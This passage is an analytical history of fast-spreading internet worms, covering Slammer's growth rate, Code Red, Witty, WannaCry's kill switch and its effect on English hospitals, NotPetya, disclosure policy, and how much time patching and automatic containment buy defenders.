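Moore and colleagues report that Slammer's doubling time in the first minute was 8.5 seconds, which gives a growth rate K of 0.693/8.5 = 0.0815 per second. If a worm starts from one of V vulnerable machines, the time T it takes to infect half of them is ln(V − 1)/K. For 75,000 machines, that is 11.2/0.0815, or about 138 seconds. Going from half to 90 per cent takes another ln 9/K, or 27 seconds, for a total of about 165 seconds.

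| Seconds after release | Infected machines | Share of the 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 133 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 1,500 | 2% |
| 120 | 14,300 | 19% |
| 138 | 37,500 | 50% |
| 150 | 54,800 | 73% |
| 165 | 67,700 | 90% |

After one minute, the worm has infected only one in 560 vulnerable machines, although more than a third of the time it takes to infect 90 per cent of them has passed. Few people would notice anything unusual at this point. In the first half of the third minute, it infects another 40,000 machines.

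The inputs are less certain than the table suggests. Moore and colleagues estimated that each infected machine averaged roughly 4,000 scans a second early in the outbreak. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, that rate gives K = 0.070 and a doubling time of almost ten seconds. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds requires V to be about 87,500, which is quite possible because 75,000 is a minimum. The researchers monitored a small sample of the internet's addresses and counted 74,856 infected machines that scanned them. A mistake in Slammer's random number generator confined each copy to part of the internet, so some infected machines never scanned a monitored address.

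The doubling time of 8.5 seconds may be too long. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, an earlier report by the same team (Moore, Paxson and colleagues), derives it from an estimate that each infected machine initially infected about seven others a minute, or one every 8.6 seconds. But newly infected machines start infecting others at once, so the total grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 8.6 seconds, rather than 2. Seven infections a minute gives K = 0.117 and a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. At that rate, an unhindered Slammer would have infected 90 per cent of the machines in 115 seconds instead of 165.

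### Why Code Red took hours

Code Red, the worm of July 2001, also chose its targets at random and had almost five times as many machines to find, yet it took most of a day to spread. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to its traffic and obtained K = 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. (Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes, perhaps because of the same slip as with Slammer.) At that rate, the equation predicts that an outbreak starting from one machine would reach half of 359,000 machines in 7.1 hours. Code Red began to spread in earnest at about 10:00 UTC, and the fitted curve reaches its halfway point 6.9 hours later. Moore and colleagues found in their Code Red study that the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute at its height.

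Slammer and Code Red differed mainly in s, the number of scans per second. Code Red had to open a connection before it could send itself to a machine, which meant sending a request and waiting for an answer. Most internet addresses belong to no machine or to one that does not respond, so most requests went unanswered. The worm made about 100 attempts at a time but managed only about six scans a second in total, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides for network operators by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues. At that rate an average attempt took more than 16 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting.

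Slammer could exploit the flaw in SQL Server and infect a machine with a single packet, so it didn't have to wait for a reply. An infected machine could send packets one after another, as fast as its internet connection allowed. A connection of one megabit per second, slow even for an office at the time, carried about 280 packets a second. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 a second.

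Slammer's machines therefore sent several hundred times as many scans as Code Red's but had about a fifth as many targets. Together, these make K very roughly 150 times Code Red's, which agrees with the observed difference of about a factor of 100. The formula is only approximate, however. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 scans a second from machines with Code Red, not six, which would make K 3.3 per hour instead of 1.8.

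Code Red also shows the effect of V. When it started spreading again on 1 August 2001, Staniford and colleagues found that K had fallen to about 0.7 per hour. Since the program was the same, they inferred that slightly less than 40 per cent of the original machines were still vulnerable. The survey of infected machines described earlier found only about a third patched by then, so some of the unpatched machines were probably switched off or behind a filter.

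### Why the real outbreak was slower than the equation

The equation assumes that s stays constant, which cannot be true when tens of thousands of machines send packets as fast as they can. Infected servers in the same building share one connection to the internet. Once that connection is full, another infected server takes capacity from the others without adding to the total number of scans. Weaver and colleagues report that Slammer filled some local connections in less than a minute. Some networks failed completely, and their infected machines could no longer reach other networks.

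Total traffic peaked after about three minutes at more than 55 million scans a second. Across 75,000 machines, that averages about 730 scans a second each, less than a fifth of the early average of 4,000.

With the total stuck at 55 million scans per second, the worm scanned each internet address every 78 seconds on average. The number of vulnerable machines it had not yet found then halved every 54 seconds, whereas under the equation it would have halved every 8.5 seconds in the last stage. Even if the worm had found no machines before it reached full traffic, it would have infected 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines three minutes later, about six minutes after release.

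That rough estimate is consistent with the ten minutes usually quoted, but it assumes that scans reached all parts of the internet equally well. Moore and colleagues estimate that scans at this rate would take a little more than ten minutes to cover 90 per cent of all addresses, but they don't show the calculation. Nobody recorded when each machine caught the worm. The researchers could see only when a machine first scanned one of the addresses they monitored, and they inferred the share infected from the total scanning rate. A data collection fault also cut off their best record of the first minutes after two minutes and 40 seconds. "Within ten minutes" is therefore a well-founded inference with some room for error.

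### How long people took

The outbreak began shortly before 05:30 UTC, which was 12:30 a.m. on Saturday on the American east coast. Network operators discussed it as it happened on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, so their messages show how long each step took. The times below are measured from 05:30 UTC.

- **34 minutes:** Alex Rubenstein wrote in *Level3 routing issues?* (2003) that nearly half of the ports on one network were in a state of alarm. The message asked whether anyone else was seeing this and gave no cause.
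- **49 minutes:** Another operator, Aaron Burnett, replied in the same thread that packets were arriving from all over the world for port 1434. A port number tells the receiving computer which program a packet is meant for.
- **62 minutes:** Vig (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, suggested that a new worm was attacking Microsoft's SQL Server. The list's archive dates the message 16 minutes after Vig wrote it.
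- **93 minutes:** Ashdown (2003), replying to *New worm / port 1434?*, advised everyone to block traffic to the port in both directions. One archive of the list received this advice 67 minutes later.
- **101 minutes:** On the Bugtraq list, Bacarella (2003) gave similar advice under the title *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!*
- **162 minutes:** The internet provider Hurricane Electric had temporarily blocked the port, according to Leber (2003) in the *New worm / port 1434?* thread.
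- **281 minutes:** Call (2003) reported in that thread that a filter was now in place everywhere the network met the outside world. The worm's traffic had made up almost 20 per cent of the total.

Even after someone correctly named the worm's target, others were unsure. Tancsa (2003) asked whether it was really SQL Server, since that program normally used port 1433. Debus (2003) found no security notice about the port later than May 2002 and thought the problem was entirely new, although the patch had come out in July. More than two and a half hours into the outbreak, Coates (2003) identified it as an old worm and pointed to a warning from 1996.

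These people responded quickly, working out the cause in about an hour in the middle of the night while the worm was disrupting some of the networks they were using to write to each other. During the Morris worm of 1988, the first public warning came about six and a half hours after release, according to Moore and colleagues' history of earlier worms. But the first alarm in the 2003 thread still came about half an hour after an unhindered Slammer would have infected 90 per cent of its targets, and the advice to block the port came an hour after that. Operators would have had to respond more than 30 times as fast just to issue that advice within 165 seconds. Weaver and colleagues estimate that the time available for a useful response was between 30 seconds and one minute.

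Better communication would not have let operators respond in time either. An operator who sees traffic suddenly rise has to rule out a broken router or an attack on one customer, find out what the packets have in common, and make sure that blocking them won't cut off something important. Other operators then have to do the same or trust the first one. Even if each step had taken only one minute, the worm would have finished spreading before they were done.

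### How the operators stopped the traffic

Filters that discarded every packet addressed to port 1434 finally reduced the flood. Moore and colleagues say that many sites installed them within an hour. In their slides, Weaver and colleagues put the start of a substantial response at two to three hours, which fits the messages on the operators' list better. In both accounts, the filters came far too late to limit the number of infected machines and only kept those machines from clogging the network further.

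The operators were also lucky that Slammer's packets were easy to recognise and that few important services used port 1434 across the internet, so they could block the port with little harm. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, filtering that port would also have blocked the web, which Moore and colleagues think could have done more damage than the worm.

Restarting a server removed Slammer, because the worm existed only in the machine's working memory. But an unpatched server could be reinfected within minutes of going back online, so its owner had to install the patch before reconnecting it.

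One advantage of the heavy traffic was that it made infected machines easy to spot. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and owners might never have found many of the infected machines.

### The damage

Slammer did harm because its copies filled the connections that other programs needed. It contained no instructions to delete or steal anything. One infected server could usually send much more data than its site's internet connection could carry, so a single server could cut off everyone in the building. The number of different destinations further burdened routers, the machines that pass packets between networks, and some ran out of memory or processing power and crashed.

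Most of the services that failed were ones their users would not have associated with databases. Some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and airlines cancelled flights. In Bellevue, Washington, emergency operators' data-entry terminals failed. Dacey relays reports that describe this failure more dramatically, as the shutdown of an emergency call centre. South Korea had 12 per cent of the infected addresses, more than any other country except the United States.

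Accounts of the damage to the internet as a whole differ. The trade publication eWeek reported that the worm overloaded several of the root servers, which are at the top of the system that translates internet names into addresses. Herbert (2003), in a reply to Bacarella's warning, relayed reports that one of the largest networks had temporarily lost most of its links to others. Moore and colleagues found that most of these large networks stayed stable. Both can be true, since the failure of one network disrupts many users even when the others stay stable. eWeek also reported 200,000 infected machines without giving a source. Moore and colleagues' minimum of 75,000 is better supported, though the true number was certainly higher.

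Some of the worst failures came long after the worm had stopped spreading. In Vancouver, cash machines and shop payment terminals stopped working for a couple of hours from 11 a.m. on Saturday, more than 13 hours after the outbreak began. By then many internet providers had filters in place, but a filter at the edge of a network does nothing about infected machines inside it.

The Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio had this problem. Its owner's firewall blocked port 1434, the port Slammer used, but a consultant's company had a separate line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) explained in a notice to other plants that the worm came through this line from an infected server at the company. It then spread from the corporate network to the plant's own network and overloaded it. That afternoon the operators lost a display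 of safety information for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

The systems that control and protect the reactor were unaffected, and the commission did not consider the event significant. But the plant's computer engineers had not known that the patch existed, and the information technology staff had not told them about the work done after a 2002 order that warned plants about connections that bypass their defences. Information about an available protection never reached the people who needed it, as also happened at Equifax 14 years later.

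### Faster worms in theory, and Witty

Researchers had expected something like Slammer. In a 2002 paper, Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that infected almost all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in roughly 15 minutes, and named it a Warhol worm after Andy Warhol's remark about 15 minutes of fame. They also argued that a "flash worm", whose author knew in advance where the vulnerable machines were, could infect nearly all of them in less than 30 seconds. Code Red had taken hours, so this may have sounded far-fetched. Within months, Slammer spread in less than 15 minutes using only random scanning.

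Two years later, some of the same researchers concluded that their estimate of 30 seconds had been far too cautious. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) simulated a version of Slammer that didn't have to search for vulnerable machines. It infected 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds and 99 per cent in 1.2 seconds. In their measurements, a packet took an average of 103 milliseconds to cross the internet, so the worm reached 95 per cent in about the time of five crossings, which leaves little room for a faster one. A worm that had to wait for replies would need 1.3 seconds to reach 95 per cent. Slammer was much faster than Code Red because it didn't wait for replies, but this matters much less when a worm no longer wastes time on addresses where nobody answers.

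The 510-millisecond figure is a theoretical limit, because the simulation assumes a complete and correct list of a million targets. Real lists go out of date as owners move, patch or switch off machines, and the researchers point out that errors in the list could leave large numbers of machines uninfected. Nobody had reported a flash worm when they wrote. The difference between half a second and Slammer's few minutes matters little to defenders, because people can't respond in time to either.

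Slammer's victims had had six months to patch, but the owners hit by the Witty worm had about a day. On 18 March 2004 the firewall maker Internet Security Systems announced a vulnerability in several of its products, as did the company that had found the flaw. Corrected versions were available. Witty began spreading the following evening. According to *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004), this was the shortest known interval at the time between the announcement of a flaw and a worm that used it. Patching after ten days, as Beattie and colleagues had recommended, would have been too late. So would patching after two days, which is within today's three-day limit for American federal agencies.

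Only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, and the worm infected most of them within 45 minutes. Until then, people who used uncommon software had thought they were fairly safe from worms, because random scans would rarely find their machines. Moore and colleagues had warned after Slammer that this was no longer true, and had calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour.

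Witty also had a head start, as it was active on 110 machines within ten seconds. Random scanning could not have spread it that quickly, so its author must have had a list of targets or already controlled some machines. At the peak, infected machines sent an average of 970 packets a second, which gives K = 0.0027 per second in the growth equation and a doubling time of a little over four minutes. Starting from 110 machines, the worm would reach 90 per cent of vulnerable machines after about 42 minutes, close to what Shannon and Moore observed. Starting from one machine, it would have taken about 71 minutes.

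Unlike Slammer, Witty destroyed data by repeatedly overwriting random parts of the hard disk until the computer crashed, often permanently. Half of the infected machines had become inactive within 12 hours, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to this damage. A destructive worm with Slammer's speed and number of targets would have damaged at least 75,000 database servers in the same way.

The victims had followed security experts' advice and bought firewall software, and the worm got in through that software. Shannon and Moore conclude that relying on users to install patches "has failed spectacularly" and that software makers have to prevent more flaws. This is too harsh a judgement of patching in general, because most attackers don't arrive within a day and a prompt patch keeps many of them out. But even a diligent owner who was away from the computer that Friday would have been unprotected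 unless the software had updated itself.

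## How WannaCry used a flaw that had been patched two months earlier

WannaCry's victims had 59 days to patch before it began spreading on 12 May 2017, compared with about a day for Witty's victims. WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2018), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, on the damage to the health service in England.

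WannaCry exploited a flaw in the first version of Server Message Block (SMB), which Windows computers use to share files. Microsoft's patch notice, *MS17-010* (2017), explains that an attacker could run code on a computer by sending it specially crafted messages. The NSA had known about the flaw for years and had an exploit for it called EternalBlue. A group known as the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit and published it. The NSA had warned Microsoft when it learned of the theft, so the patch was out before the exploit was published, as the security specialist Schneier recounts in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*.

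| Date in 2017 | Days after the patch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0 | Microsoft releases MS17-010 for the versions of Windows it supports |
| 17 March | 3 | NHS Digital, the English health service's technology body, tells hospitals to install it |
| 14 April | 31 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 28 April | 45 | NHS Digital repeats its warning |
| 12 May | 59 | WannaCry breaks out; a researcher activates its kill switch; Microsoft offers a free patch for three unsupported systems |
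| 27 June | 105 | NotPetya, a second worm, uses the same flaw |

Owners had plenty of warning. Two days after the patch was released, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017) urged them to install it. When the exploits leaked, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) told customers that the company had already patched most of the flaws involved, and CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) warned that unsupported software was particularly at risk. Beattie and colleagues had recommended two possible delays for seeing whether a patch caused trouble. Even an owner who chose the longer one, 30 days, would have installed this patch on 13 April, the day before the leak.

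### The kill switch

The outbreak began at about 9 a.m. British time. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how it ended. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who wrote as MalwareTech, was on holiday and came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. to find reports of attacks on hospitals across the country. He ran a copy of the worm on a test machine, saw that it tried to contact an unregistered internet domain, and registered it.

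Registering the domain was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand domains that infected machines contacted for instructions in the previous year. Researchers had also tracked Conficker this way. He didn't know that WannaCry used this domain differently. When the worm started on a new machine, it tried to connect to the domain. It shut down if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the files and kept spreading. Once the domain was registered, new copies of the worm that could reach it did no harm.

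Hutchins did not learn for hours that he had stopped the attack. At about 6:23 p.m. he asked an employee to check the worm's code, and the employee wrongly concluded that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins then ran the worm again and nothing happened. When he blocked its connection to the domain, it encrypted the test machine. The domain had gone live between 2:30 and 6:23, so WannaCry had spread unhindered for five and a half to nine and a half hours, whereas Slammer would have finished spreading long before Hutchins got home.

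Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, argues that someone was bound to register the domain, since so many researchers look for such domains. It was lucky that the worm stopped spreading when the domain answered. Hutchins thinks the worm's authors wanted to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests even to domains that don't exist. Others think they wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Grooten finds neither explanation convincing, because there were better ways to do both and the worm's authors should have expected someone to register the domain quickly.

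The kill switch did not fix the flaw or restore any files. It also failed on machines that couldn't reach the domain, so a company that blocked the domain as suspicious would have disabled its own protection. Hutchins warned that the worm's authors could remove the check and try again. Soon afterwards, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Released Guidance for WannaCrypt* relayed reports of a second version without the check.

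### The damage to hospitals in England

England's health service consists largely of trusts, which run hospitals or other services in their areas. WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 reported disruption without an infection. (The National Audit Office at first counted 81 affected trusts, with staff locked out at 37.) Many of the 46 had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time. Others depended on data from an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practices and eight other organisations.

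Trusts reported 6,912 cancelled appointments. NHS England, which led the response, estimated the total at 19,494 by adding the usual number of follow-up appointments. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled. Five trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals, though nobody recorded how many patients this affected. No trust reported harm to a patient, and officials said that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million, most of it for computer work after the attack.

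Trusts began reporting problems in the late morning. NHS England's emergency team learned of them at 1:06 p.m., declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and took charge at 6:45 p.m. By then the domain was live. The department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it locally, so trusts reported the attack to various bodies, including the police. With email down, staff used WhatsApp on their own phones.

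Of the infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east. NHS England believes that the worm reached these regions earlier in the day, before the kill switch took effect. A further 21 trusts had machines that contacted the domain but were never locked. Some of these trusts may have contacted it only as part of their own security checks, but if all 21 were infected, the kill switch kept the number of locked trusts at 34 instead of 55.

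NHS Digital had told trusts to install the patch on 17 March and again on 28 April, but nobody had a formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack it had also inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. The inspections were voluntary, and NHS Digital could not order a trust to fix anything. Trusts had generally overestimated their readiness. Since all 88 had failed, the inspections would not have predicted which trusts would suffer. If the 148 uninspected trusts were no better, about six in seven trusts with poor security escaped infection.

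### Most infected computers ran Windows 7

Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, although many news reports blamed Windows XP, a 2001 system that Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Colon's *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say* reports that the security company Kaspersky found Windows 7 on 98 per cent of infected machines. Kaspersky's research director, Costin Raiu, told Computerworld that the company had seen fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of them apparently testers infecting their own machines. Kaspersky sees only computers that run its software, and Ars Technica also gives a lower figure for Windows 7, 67 per cent, from the security ratings company BitSight.

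Most infected devices in the English health service also ran Windows 7, but this alone proves little because more than 90 per cent of all its devices ran it. About 5 per cent ran XP. If XP had been as easy to infect as Windows 7, it would have accounted for roughly one in 19 of the health service's infections. In Kaspersky's worldwide data, XP accounted for less than one infection in 1,000.

The reason may be that EternalBlue, as WannaCry used it, didn't work properly on XP. According to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, the security company Kryptos Logic could not infect an XP machine in tests using the exploit alone, because the machine crashed or the worm failed to load. XP machines were still at risk, since a crash can take a hospital scanner out of service.

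Some medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, had XP built in. Trusts could not update these machines themselves and depended on the suppliers, whose support was often poor. Trusts could have isolated the machines from the rest of the network, but staff might then have had to carry results by hand. By 19 May, NHS England had identified 1,220 pieces of infected diagnostic equipment, 1 per cent of the total. Replacing every XP machine would not have protected a trust that hadn't applied the free, already available patch for Windows 7.

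### How one open machine exposed the others

A small share of unpatched machines can be enough for a worm. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 computers and has patched 96 per cent of them, which leaves 200 open. Outsiders can reach ten of the 5,000. If those ten are no better patched than the rest, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.96^10 = 34 per cent

Once the worm has infected that one machine, it can attack the other 199 from inside the network, where the firewall at the edge doesn't protect them. It also finds them much faster than it would on the internet. If the hospital's network has 65,536 possible addresses, one in 328 belongs to a vulnerable machine. A random scan of the whole internet would succeed that often only if 13 million machines were vulnerable.

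The patched computers don't protect the others, because an infected computer can try every address on the network. Immune people can break a chain of infection because someone with a disease meets a limited number of people. If the hospital halved the number of vulnerable machines to 100, the worm would at first spread half as fast, but it would still reach nearly all of them unless someone stopped it.

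The audit's figures are consistent with this. Organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected, and 23 of the 34 infected trusts had more staff than the median trust. If size made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. But the figures don't show how much the spread inside the network contributed, because large trusts also have more machines through which a worm can enter, and mergers had left some with many versions of Windows to maintain.

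In August 2018, staff at the chipmaker TSMC connected a new machine to the factory network without first checking it for malicious software, and a variant of WannaCry spread from it to unpatched Windows 7 computers. TSMC expected the resulting stoppage to cost about 3 per cent of its revenue for the quarter.

The National Audit Office found that trusts could have kept WannaCry out by managing their internet-facing firewalls, whether or not they had patched. The worm entered through port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. Outsiders seldom need a hospital's shared folders, so blocking the port at the edge of the network would have caused little disruption. Blocking it everywhere inside the hospital would have been much harder because staff need file sharing. WannaCry also travelled through N3, the network that connected NHS sites, and a trust that filtered only traffic from the public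 internet might not have blocked it there. NHS Digital found no case of the worm spreading through NHS email, although Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) had said on the day of the attack that some attacks used malicious attachments.

### NotPetya and the patched machines

On 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry, a worm called NotPetya used the same flaw but could also infect machines that had the patch. It worked roughly as follows:

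1. The attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used, and sent NotPetya to its customers as an update. Customers who installed updates promptly were among the first victims.
2. On each infected computer, NotPetya searched the memory for the passwords of people who had logged in.
3. It used those passwords and Windows' own administration tools to install itself on other computers that accepted them.
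4. It also tried EternalBlue and a related leaked exploit, EternalRomance. MS17-010 protected machines against both.
5. It encrypted the disk and demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

The patch blocked only the fourth step. Suppose an administrator at the example hospital had logged in to one of the 200 unpatched computers with a password that worked on all 5,000. NotPetya could then have infected the 4,800 patched machines without exploiting any flaw in them. To prevent this, the hospital would have had to give administrators separate passwords for different groups of machines, or stop ordinary computers from controlling one another.

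*The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Andy Greenberg, *Wired*, 2018) is the fullest public account of the losses. It gives a White House estimate of more than $10 billion, which Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed. The drug maker Merck lost $870 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Together with three other large companies, they lost about $2.3 billion, so more than three quarters of the White House estimate has no published breakdown. Greenberg puts the cost of WannaCry at between $4 billion and $8 billion.

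NotPetya spread through some networks faster than anyone could respond. Greenberg reports that it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Maersk needed a copy of its directory of users and machines to rebuild its network. The only copy left was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the worm arrived. Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya had no kill switch that could stop it worldwide. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military for the attack.

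### The dispute over blame

Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, blamed the health service for its losses from WannaCry. He called the attack relatively unsophisticated and said basic security practice could have prevented it. He was right about most infected machines, since a free patch had been available for two months. But the trusts' managers did not create the flaw or the exploit, and they had no control over many of their scanners.

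Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the US government for stockpiling software flaws. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the leak to the American military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen" and called on governments to report flaws to software makers instead of keeping them. Smith accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for security but insisted that customers had to install updates. Microsoft had written the faulty code, so it had an interest in emphasising the responsibility of the government and customers.

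The US government decides whether to report a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to Defense One (2017), officials from several agencies vote on each flaw, and if they decide to keep it secret, they reconsider after three months to a year. They consider how much spies need the flaw, how dangerous it would be in a criminal's hands, and whether someone else is likely to find it. Schneier quotes an NSA director's claim that the government discloses 91 per cent of the flaws it finds. But he also cites reports that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, and argues that a process that left such a dangerous flaw unpatched for years was not serving national security well.

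Much depends on how often other people find the same flaw. Schneier and two colleagues put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while researchers at the Rand Corporation found less than 6 per cent in a smaller sample. If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw grows as follows:

| Yearly rate | Within six months | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 27% |
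| 15% | 8% | 56% |
| 20% | 11% | 67% |

Schneier proposes a six-month limit on secrecy, with one possible extension. Even at the Rand researchers' lower rediscovery rate, keeping a flaw secret for five years carries a considerable risk. The table also leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue became public. Other spies may also obtain an exploit once an agency uses it. The Hacker News' *nsa hacking tools* summarises Symantec's findings that a group linked to China used some NSA-linked exploits almost a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. NSA staff reply that they use kinds of flaws unknown to outside researchers, which would make rediscovery rarer.

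If the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, Microsoft would still have been supporting XP and would have patched it for free. Owners would also have had years instead of weeks to install the patch before the outbreak, which would have made WannaCry less dangerous. But early disclosure would not have ruled out a worm. Owners' delays also left WannaCry plenty of targets, and Conficker had spread through a flaw that already had a patch.

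The case against Microsoft for ending free support is weaker. Until the day of the outbreak, it supplied patches for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 only to customers with special support contracts. That day, it released the patch for this flaw to everyone, a step it called "highly unusual". Critics could fairly ask why it hadn't done so in March, though an earlier free patch would have prevented only a small part of the damage because so few XP machines caught WannaCry. Regular free patches would also have given owners less reason to replace XP, which was already 15 years old.

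Outsiders still can't check how well the American procedure works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first figures in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which counts 39 flaws that the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years. The government doesn't collect information on whether anyone patched the flaws. Zetter points out in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the number of flaws the government kept secret remains unknown. If the 91 per cent disclosure rate still held for the 29 new disclosures, it would have kept about three, though even one flaw like EternalBlue could cause a disaster.

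Michael Daniel, who oversaw the procedure under President Obama, now argues that it has to change because people are using AI to find a growing number of flaws (*After the Flood*, with Jason Healey, 2026). If AI makes it easier for others to find a flaw that an agency is keeping secret, the rates in the table will rise, and the case for short limits will become stronger.

### What owners fixed afterwards

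The outbreak prompted many owners to patch. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44 per cent of general practices in England had the necessary patches. But in May 2019, two years after the outbreak, TechCrunch reported that as many as 1.7 million internet-connected machines were still vulnerable to the leaked exploits, not counting those behind firewalls. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue only on 10 February 2022, a few months after starting the catalogue, and gave federal agencies until 10 August to patch it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017).

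The health service began checking whether trusts followed its warnings. On the day of the attack, NHS England told trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or dealt with the infection. It later asked every trust's board to make sure staff had acted on all 39 security alerts issued between March and May. The health department told local bodies to replace unsupported software, or manage the risk, by April 2018. That month it agreed a deal with Microsoft to move the service to Windows 10.

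By February 2018, NHS Digital had inspected 200 trusts against the security standard, and all of them had failed. Its deputy chief executive told Parliament that the standard was hard to meet, but that some trusts had failed solely because of missing patches.

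## What can stop a worm when people are too slow

WannaCry stopped spreading because a researcher happened to register the right domain, and Slammer stopped because it had run out of machines to infect. A defence that doesn't rely on luck must either be in place before the outbreak, such as patches, firewalls and divided networks, or act automatically during it. Blocking a worm's traffic or isolating infected machines during an outbreak is called containment.

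### What earlier patching buys

In the growth equation, the rate K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so patching slows a worm as well as leaving it fewer victims. If owners had patched 90 per cent of Slammer's 75,000 victims in time, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 to 85 seconds. Starting from one machine, it would have infected half of the remaining 7,500 after

ln(7,499) / 0.00815 = 1,095 seconds

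or about 18 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of patching.

| Already patched | Still vulnerable | Doubling time | Half infected after | 90% infected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 90% | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 750 | 14 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| 99.9% | 75 | 2 hours 22 minutes | 15 hours | 22 hours |

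In 2003 the advice to block Slammer's port went out after about an hour and a half, and filtering had a substantial effect after two to three hours. With 90 per cent of machines patched, both would have come far too late. With 99 per cent patched, the worm would have infected about a tenth of the 750 unpatched machines by the time of the advice, and most of them before the filters were widespread. People would have enough time to respond only at the patching level in the last row, and few programs are ever patched that thoroughly. Chrome, the fastest-patched program in the table from Nappa and colleagues' study, typically took more than a year to reach even 95 per cent.

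Patching 90 per cent of the machines would still have spared 67,500 of them, which is reason enough to do it. But 18 minutes is a generous estimate, because Slammer would have needed less than nine minutes if it had started from 110 machines, as Witty did. A worm that can exploit several flaws also has more targets than the machines left unpatched for any one of them.

### How quickly containment has to start

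In 2003 Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, asked how well any automatic containment system could work, whatever technology it used. They described such a system by three properties:

- **Reaction time:** how long it takes to detect an infection, pass on the information and start blocking.
- **What it blocks:** source blocking discards all traffic from machines known to be infected, while content blocking discards packets that contain the worm's code, whoever sends them.
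- **Who takes part:** every machine, some organisations at their own borders, or the large internet providers.

They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending ten scans a second. Each outbreak ran for 24 hours, which they considered the least time specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure. A worm that happens to find a few vulnerable machines early can get well ahead of the average, so they ran each case at least 100 times and used the level of infection that 95 per cent of the outbreaks stayed below.

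If every machine takes part, source blocking must start within 20 minutes, or content blocking within two hours, to hold the worm to 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines. For a limit of 10 per cent, the deadlines are 25 minutes for source blocking and three hours for content blocking, according to slides of preliminary results from CAIDA, the internet research centre where Moore and Shannon worked.

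The 20 minutes is roughly the average time an infected machine takes to find a vulnerable one, 2^32 / (10 · 360,000) = 1,193 seconds. If the system cuts off each machine sooner than that, the average infected machine infects less than one other, and the outbreak dies out. Content blocking can start later because recognising a single infection is enough to protect everyone from all the infected machines. The worm spreads freely until the filter is active and then stops spreading.

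Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, Moore and colleagues found that source blocking had to start within three minutes, and content blocking within 18 minutes, to hold the worm to 10 per cent. At 1,000 probes a second, content blocking had to start within two minutes. Slammer grew about 97 times as fast as the simulated Code Red. Dividing the Code Red limits by 97 gives about 12 seconds for source blocking and less than two minutes for content blocking, even if every machine on the internet took part.

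The researchers placed the computers that Code Red had infected on a map of the internet's networks to see what happens with fewer participants. The table shows the results for a worm that sends ten probes a second, with content blocking beginning after two hours.

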